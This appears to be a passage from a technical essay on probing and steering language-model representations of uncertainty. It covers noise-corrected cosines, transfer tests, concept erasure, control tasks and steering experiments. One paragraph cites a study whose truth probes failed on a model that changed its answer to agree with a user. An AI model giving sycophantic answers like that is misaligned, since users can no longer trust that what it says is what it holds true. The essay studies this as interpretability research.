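The earlier example with doubt and chance extends to three numbers and all three kinds. Let the averages be (0, 0, 0) for certain sentences, (1, 0, 0) for doubt, (0, 1, 0) for hearsay and (0, 0, 1) for chance. The three vectors have length 1 and share nothing. A researcher who puts equal numbers of each kind into one "uncertain" class gets an average of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so the pooled direction, scaled to length 1, is

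*p* = (1, 1, 1) / √3.

The dot product of *p* with each of the three vectors is 1/√3, or about 0.58, so along the pooled direction each kind lies 0.58 of its full distance from the certain sentences. If the sentences in every class scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each direction, the pooled probe has an AUROC of 0.91 for each kind. A probe for one kind has an AUROC of 0.99 on that kind but 0.50 on the other two, because their averages are the same as the certain average along that probe's direction.

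As with two kinds, the pooled probe's success doesn't show that the model has a single direction. The separation shrinks slowly as kinds are added, and for ten orthogonal kinds it would still be 1/√10, or about 0.32, of the full distance.

Cohen and colleagues reported a similar pattern after training an extra probe on all 16 of their question sets together. The other probes had near-zero cosines with each other, but this one had larger cosines with them, as one would expect if it combined unrelated directions. In the three-number example, *p* has a cosine of 0.58 with vectors whose cosines with each other are zero.

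Ying and colleagues found that their truth probes for Llama-3.3-70B transferred well between the five types of truth but almost completely failed on two kinds of lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user. In the other, it was told to play a dishonest person, so making a true statement went against the instruction. A probe trained on all the types of truth and both kinds of lying did well on all of them.

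Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that single-type probes fail to find it. This is right if a general direction is any direction along which all the types separate, since *p* would count as one too. But that doesn't show that the types have a component in common. They allow for this, suggesting that their general directions may be superpositions of specific ones.

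A better test is to leave one kind out of training and then test the probe on it. In the example, a probe trained on doubt and hearsay has the direction (1, 1, 0), which is at a right angle to chance, so it fails on chance. If half of each vector's squared length were shared, chance would keep 58% of its distance along the direction for doubt and hearsay combined, compared with 50% along the direction for doubt alone. The combined figure is higher because averaging two kinds dilutes what is specific to each.

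### Cosines that noise creates or hides

Measured averages contain noise, and subtracting the same certain average from all three kinds puts the same noise into every vector. Suppose that a model represents all four versions identically, and that the noise in each average has an expected squared length of *q*. Then *v*(doubt) and *v*(hearsay) each contain the noise of two averages, so their squared lengths are about 2*q*. The certain average appears in both and contributes *q* to their dot product. The expected cosine is about

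*q* / 2*q* = 0.5,

which could easily pass for a shared component. If the certain sample is *r* times as large as the others, the figure falls to 1/(1 + *r*), or 0.09 for a sample ten times as large.

Using separate baselines removes the problem. A researcher can divide the lottery, jury and dice scenarios into three groups, and compute *v*(doubt) from the doubt and certain versions of one group, *v*(hearsay) from another and *v*(chance) from the last. This makes the noise in the three vectors independent, and the topic still cancels within each group. The researcher can then rotate the groups and average the cosines to use all the data.

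Using separate samples of the baseline doesn't help if the baseline differs systematically from everything else. *Diversity by Design* (2025) describes this problem in genetics, where researchers test predictions of how a genetic change alters a cell. They often do this by correlating the predicted and actual differences from untreated control cells. If the controls differ systematically from all the treated cells, a method that always predicts the average treated cell can score well without learning anything about the particular change. A baseline of sentences that express certainty has the same problem if they all lack *may*, even if it is divided into many groups.

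One check is to leave out the certain sentences and subtract one kind of uncertain sentence from another. Liu (2026) did this with wrong answers to medical questions in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*. The errors came from missing knowledge, faulty logic, or long reasoning on questions the model usually got right. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors between correct answers and each type of error had an average cosine of 0.82.

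Liu then subtracted the average for missing knowledge from the average for the long-reasoning failures. The difference had a cosine of 0.86 with the direction between wrong and correct answers, so these two types of failure differed largely in degree. Similarly, if μ(doubt) − μ(chance) lay along the shared direction, doubt and chance would differ mainly in strength. Liu's finding may not carry over to other models, though, since the average cosine between the failure vectors was only 0.34 in Qwen2.5-7B.

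Noise can also make a shared direction look like several. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) gives a formula for the expected cosine between two estimates of the same difference in means, each from half of the data:

cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = *n*ρ²/*d*.

Here *n* is the number of examples per class, *d* is the number of dimensions, and ρ is the distance between the true averages divided by the standard deviation of the noise. If ρ is 5, an ideal linear probe would be right 99% of the time. Yet in 4,096 dimensions, the expected cosine is 0.23 with 200 examples per class (κ = 1.22) and 0.75 with 2,000.

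The formula assumes that noise is equally large in every direction, so measuring the agreement between halves of the data directly is safer. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) did this by dividing patients into two groups. For the lottery items, all versions of a scenario should go into the same half. The cosine between the directions estimated from the two halves shows how much agreement to expect from two estimates of the same direction.

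A full sample gives a more reliable vector than half of one. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses the Spearman–Brown formula to adjust for this:

*R* = 2*r* / (1 + *r*).

If the two halves for doubt have a cosine *r* of 0.60, the reliability *R* of the full vector is 0.75. Suppose chance has the same reliability and the measured cosine between the two full vectors is 0.60. Dividing this cosine by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities gives an estimated true cosine of 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. When the reliabilities are close to zero, the corrected value is too unstable to use and can exceed 1.

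A high cosine doesn't prove that two directions are the same either. The clinical study on risk classification also subtracted one direction from a similar one and checked whether the remainder could rank unseen patients. A remainder made only of noise would rank them with an AUROC near 0.5. The same test on new scenarios could show whether the vectors for doubt and chance differ by more than noise when their cosine is, say, 0.95.

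All of this applies to differences in means, since classifier weights also depend on how activations vary within each class. In Liu's data, probe weights and differences in means had almost the same accuracy on three types of failure (51.2% and 51.5%) but quite different geometry, with cosines of 0.23 to 0.54 for the weights.

Ying and colleagues adjust the cosine between two sets of probe weights, *a* and *b*, for the covariance Σ of the test activations:

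(*a*ᵀΣ*b*) / √(*a*ᵀΣ*a* × *b*ᵀΣ*b*).

This adjusted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well the probes transferred, against 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is unsurprising, because the adjusted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and probes whose scores rise and fall together will rank sentences similarly. The adjusted cosine is useful for describing transfer, but it doesn't explain why transfer happens.

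Reducing the number of dimensions can also raise a cosine. Liu compared the long-reasoning direction from medical questions with one from science questions and found a cosine of 0.44 in all 4,096 dimensions. The cosine rose to 0.87 with only the three main axes of variation and to 0.97 with ten. Two random directions in three dimensions have a cosine above 0.87 about 6.5% of the time, but a cosine above 0.97 in ten dimensions is far less likely by chance, so the ten-axis result is much better evidence of a shared direction.

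### The transfer table and the rank of the vectors

A full transfer test trains one probe per kind against certain sentences and tests each probe on all three kinds. The table shows the AUROCs that three simple geometries would produce, with the same scatter of 0.3 as before. For the single graded direction, the distances from the certain sentences are 1 for doubt, 0.7 for hearsay and 0.5 for chance. In the other two geometries every distance is 1, and in the mixed geometry, half of the squared length is shared across the three kinds.

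| Geometry | Trained on | Tested on doubt | Tested on hearsay | Tested on chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One graded direction | Any kind | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Shared plus specific | Doubt | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| | Hearsay | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| | Chance | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Separate directions | Doubt | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | Hearsay | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| | Chance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

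A doubt probe scores 0.88 on chance sentences under both of the first two geometries, so telling them apart requires a chance probe. With one graded direction, the chance probe also scores 0.88 on chance sentences, because they are just closer to the certain ones. If chance has a part of its own, the chance probe scores higher than the doubt probe.

Scores well below 0.50 again suggest reversed labels, as with Ying and colleagues' probe for the dishonest-person statements, which scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth. Each test should use scenarios and certain sentences that were absent from every probe's training data, so that the cells are comparable. Resampling whole scenarios rather than single sentences gives a fair estimate of the uncertainty in each cell.

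The *rank* of the three vectors is the number of independent directions they span. One graded direction gives rank 1 and separate directions give rank 3. Three measured vectors will almost always have rank 3 because of noise, so the useful quantity is how much of their total squared length lies along each main axis. For three vectors of equal length with the same cosine *c* between each pair, the shares are

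(1 + 2*c*)/3, (1 − *c*)/3 and (1 − *c*)/3.

If *c* is 0, each axis has a third of the total. If *c* is 0.5, the shares are 67%, 17% and 17%. If *c* is 1, one axis has all of it.

Pure noise can produce two of these results. With separate baselines, it gives each axis about a third, which looks like three separate directions. With a common baseline, the cosine of 0.5 gives shares of 67%, 17% and 17%, which looks like a shared part plus parts specific to each kind.

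To avoid this, a researcher can compute each dot product between vectors from different halves of the data. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it averages out. The same method works for the product of a vector with itself, which noise would otherwise inflate. The main axes of the resulting three-by-three table show how many directions the data support.

It is quite possible that the three kinds vary along two directions. One might run from certain to uncertain and the other from settled to open. Doubt and hearsay would then lie close together on the first direction, and chance would differ from them on the second.

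### Erasing the shared direction

Another approach is to remove the pooled direction, which separates certain from uncertain sentences, and then test whether a classifier can still tell the three kinds apart. In the three-number example, this moves doubt from (1, 0, 0) to (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) and shifts the other two kinds by the same amount. The distances between the kinds don't change, so they remain just as easy to separate. If the kinds instead differ only in how far they lie along one direction, removing it moves all three to the same point, and a classifier can only guess, with a one in three chance of being right.

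Removing the direction of a probe's weights can leave much of the difference between certain and uncertain sentences in place. If they differ by (1, 1) and the best probe has weights of (0.01, 1), as in the earlier example with maths questions, removing that direction leaves nearly all of the difference in the first number. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, makes the class averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. No linear classifier can then do better than guessing from how common each label is, though a nonlinear one might.

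The erasure has to work on new data. When Liu estimated three failure directions on one part of the data and tested their removal on another, accuracy changed by only 0.2 points. When the same examples were used for both steps, accuracy fell from 51.4% to 25.8%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. Removing random directions changed nothing, but this comparison was not enough to show that the three mattered. For the lottery set, the eraser and the classifier should both be fitted on training scenarios and tested on new ones.

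If a classifier can still tell the kinds apart after erasure, and word cues can't explain its success, then the kinds don't lie along a single graded direction. They could still have either entirely separate directions or a shared part plus a specific part for each kind, since they remain distinct in both cases. Erasing one kind at a time helps more. If the vectors share half of their squared length, erasing doubt lowers the cosine between hearsay and chance from 0.50 to 0.33. The cosine falls less if hearsay and chance are connected in a way that doesn't involve doubt.

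Ying and colleagues used LEACE in this way on truth. After they erased one type, new probes still worked perfectly on the remaining types they were trained on, but transferred to only some of the others. This is good evidence that the types overlap in different ways.

They also used a procedure that first removes directions found by training on all types together, then looks for directions that work for only one type. It found both general and type-specific directions. The first general direction had an accuracy between 0.85 and 1.00 on every type. But this procedure would label *p* as general in the three-number example, so it needs to be paired with the test that leaves one kind out.

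### Control tasks

Even clear transfer results may reflect a probe's ability to memorise phrases. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* in 2019 to measure this ability. They gave each word a random label, kept it the same wherever the word occurred, and trained a probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by learning which word has which label. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

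In the lottery set, "I half remember the winning colour" might get the random label *chance* in every scenario, and "the draw is tomorrow" the random label *hearsay*. If a probe identifies the true kind 95% of the time and the random label 90% of the time, its selectivity is only 5 points, and the 95% is weak evidence of how the model represents uncertainty. If it identifies the random label only 40% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing, the 95% is much more informative.

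A control task complements the word-count baseline by measuring how easily this probe could learn arbitrary labels for phrases from these activations. Neither replaces a test on new phrases, where the probe can't rely on memorised labels.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The table summarizes the tests, assuming that the researcher has corrected the cosines for noise and matched the three kinds for strength as closely as possible. "Word cues only" means that the probes respond to particular words, not to the model's representation of the situation.

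| Test | One graded direction | Shared plus specific parts | Separate directions | Word cues only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled probe, familiar wording | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Cosines between the vectors | Near 1 | Between 0 and 1 | Near 0 | High where the kinds share words |
| Transfer between kinds | As good as training on the tested kind | Above chance, but worse than that | At chance | Only where the kinds share words |
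| One kind left out of training | Works | Works partly | At chance | Depends on shared words |
| Squared length along the main axes | Nearly all on one | One large share, two smaller | Three similar shares | No fixed pattern |
| Telling the kinds apart after erasure | At chance | Works | Works | Works until the words are swapped |
| New phrases and swapped contexts | Works | Works | Works | Fails |
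| Selectivity against a control task | High | High | High | Low |

The pooled probe is the easiest test to run and the only one in the table that gives the same result in every column. The most informative tests are transfer, which separates the first three hypotheses; erasure, which confirms whether the kinds are distinct; and swapped contexts, which show whether the wording is responsible.

With the strengths matched, a classifier should fail to tell the kinds apart under "one graded direction" even before erasure.

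The results will probably differ between pairs of kinds. A probe might rely on the word *told* for hearsay and on something more general for chance. Each pair therefore needs to be tested separately, since an average over all pairs could hide an important result for one of them.

### What steering should change

A researcher can test whether the model uses any of this information by steering it with the vectors while it reads and checking how its answers change. The sentence "The winning ball may be red" works well without context because it leaves the timing and the speaker's evidence open. If the vectors represent what their labels suggest, they should have the following effects.

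| Vector added | How sure is the speaker? | Is the colour already settled? | Has anyone told the speaker the colour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | Less sure | No change | No change |
| Hearsay | Less sure or no change | No change | More often yes |
| Chance | Less sure | More often no | No change |
| Shared part | Less sure | No change | No change |

The questions take a number or a yes or no as an answer, to keep out hedged wording. If all three vectors lower the model's rating of the speaker's certainty but don't change its other answers, they probably contain little besides the component they share. Steering with the difference between two vectors, such as chance minus doubt, would also help because the subtraction cancels that component.

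Another test is to add new evidence, since Li, Wu and colleagues argue that an installed belief should be judged by how it responds to later observations. The text could continue, "My neighbour says that red is the winning colour." As with the witness to the die, this statement should raise the probability of red only if the draw is over. Adding the chance vector should therefore weaken its effect, while adding the doubt vector should not.

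The test should include more than one question. Li, Wu and colleagues told a model a coin's rate of heads and found that no new evidence changed its answer to one question, while in its answer to another, the stated rate counted as much as 54 tosses. An ideal reasoner would have answered both questions the same way. They also compared adding a vector only at the last few positions of the evidence with adding it at every position. Both methods are worth trying on the lottery texts, since a model may recover the original meaning by attending to words before the intervention.

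The closest experiment covers only doubt. Mazzaccara and colleagues looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B that make it more likely to use *might* in their stories about hidden objects. They used transcoders, which break a layer's computation into many small features, and picked the 20 most important for uncertainty. Boosting these features to 2.5 times their normal strength corrected 32 of the 34 cases in which the model had wrongly stated a certainty. Suppressing them in cases that the model had got right reduced its accuracy from 99% to 0%, while changing random features had no effect.

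The effect carried over to saying "I don't know", but not to numerical confidence ratings. A threefold boost turned 30 of 82 unjustified answers into abstentions. When the model rated its confidence from 1 to 5, the same boost changed only 1 of 241 overconfident ratings. Mazzaccara and colleagues point out that the model already gave the rating of 5 a probability of 0.95, so there was little room to move it. A lottery test could have the same problem, so it would help to check beforehand that the model's answers aren't already at an extreme.

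They go too far in seeing their result as support for the single direction that Ji and colleagues reported, because twenty features can work together without forming one direction. The experiment does show that doubt causally affects more than the choice of *might*.

### Why a good probe may steer badly

The direction that best detects a kind of uncertainty may be the wrong one to add to an activation. In the earlier example, the difference in means was (1, 1) and the probe weights were (0.01, 1). Adding the probe weights changes almost only the second number, although natural uncertain sentences differ from certain ones in both. Adding the difference in means moves an activation towards those of natural uncertain sentences.

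In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker tested this with a series of directions between the two:

*w* ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ.

Here Δμ is the difference in means, Σ is the within-class covariance, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction adjusted for covariance, which usually detects better, and a very large λ gives the plain difference in means. A larger push increases both the intended effect and the side effects, so they compared the directions at equal side effects, measured by how much each changed the model's predictions on neutral text.

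In three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the best direction for steering truthfulness or sentiment lay closer to the difference in means than the best probe did, in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. For sentiment, a direction between the two had a 27% to 56% stronger effect than the difference in means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts for probing and steering matched.

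Other comparisons are less clear. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, tried 150 concepts, from using emojis to writing as a caring friend. Their success rates, over all the steering strengths they used, were:

| Model | Difference in means (%) | Probe weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.7 | 10.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22.2 | 23.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.1 | 18.4 |

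Probe weights did much worse in one model and slightly better in two. These averages depend on which strengths went into them (45 for the difference in means and 18 for the probes), and the comparison didn't hold side effects equal. I would give more weight to Sadeghi and Becker's results, at least for the two concepts they tested.

A general direction can also steer worse than specific ones. Ying and colleagues added their truth directions to Llama-3.1-8B and measured the difference in log probability between a correct answer and a wrong one. The specific directions increased the difference by 0.05 on average, and the general one reduced it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the test used factual questions, which suited the specific directions because many of them came from factual statements. Still, a pooled uncertainty direction could also fail at steering, even if the vectors for doubt,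 hearsay and chance each work.

Steering sometimes fails even on signals that a probe can read. Liu's probe identified the long-reasoning failures with 71.6% accuracy, but 29 ways of steering against them left the model's accuracy about the same. Steering along the direction shared by all failures reduced it by 12.1 points. Liu argues that the failure signal overlaps with what the model needs to answer the question. Always guessing the more common class would have scored 66.7%, so the probe was weak, and a poor estimate of the direction may also be part of the reason.

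Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on 36 sets of questions about a chat model's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were further apart along the difference in means. This is compatible with Sadeghi and Becker's result, because a concept that is easy to detect may be easy to steer even if the best probe for it isn't the best vector to add.

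Braun also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Vectors for doubt and chance could likewise have a low cosine similarity and still change the same answers, so an experiment needs to test each vector on every question. If adding the chance vector makes the speaker seem less sure but never makes the colour seem unsettled, the model is using it as a signal of doubt.
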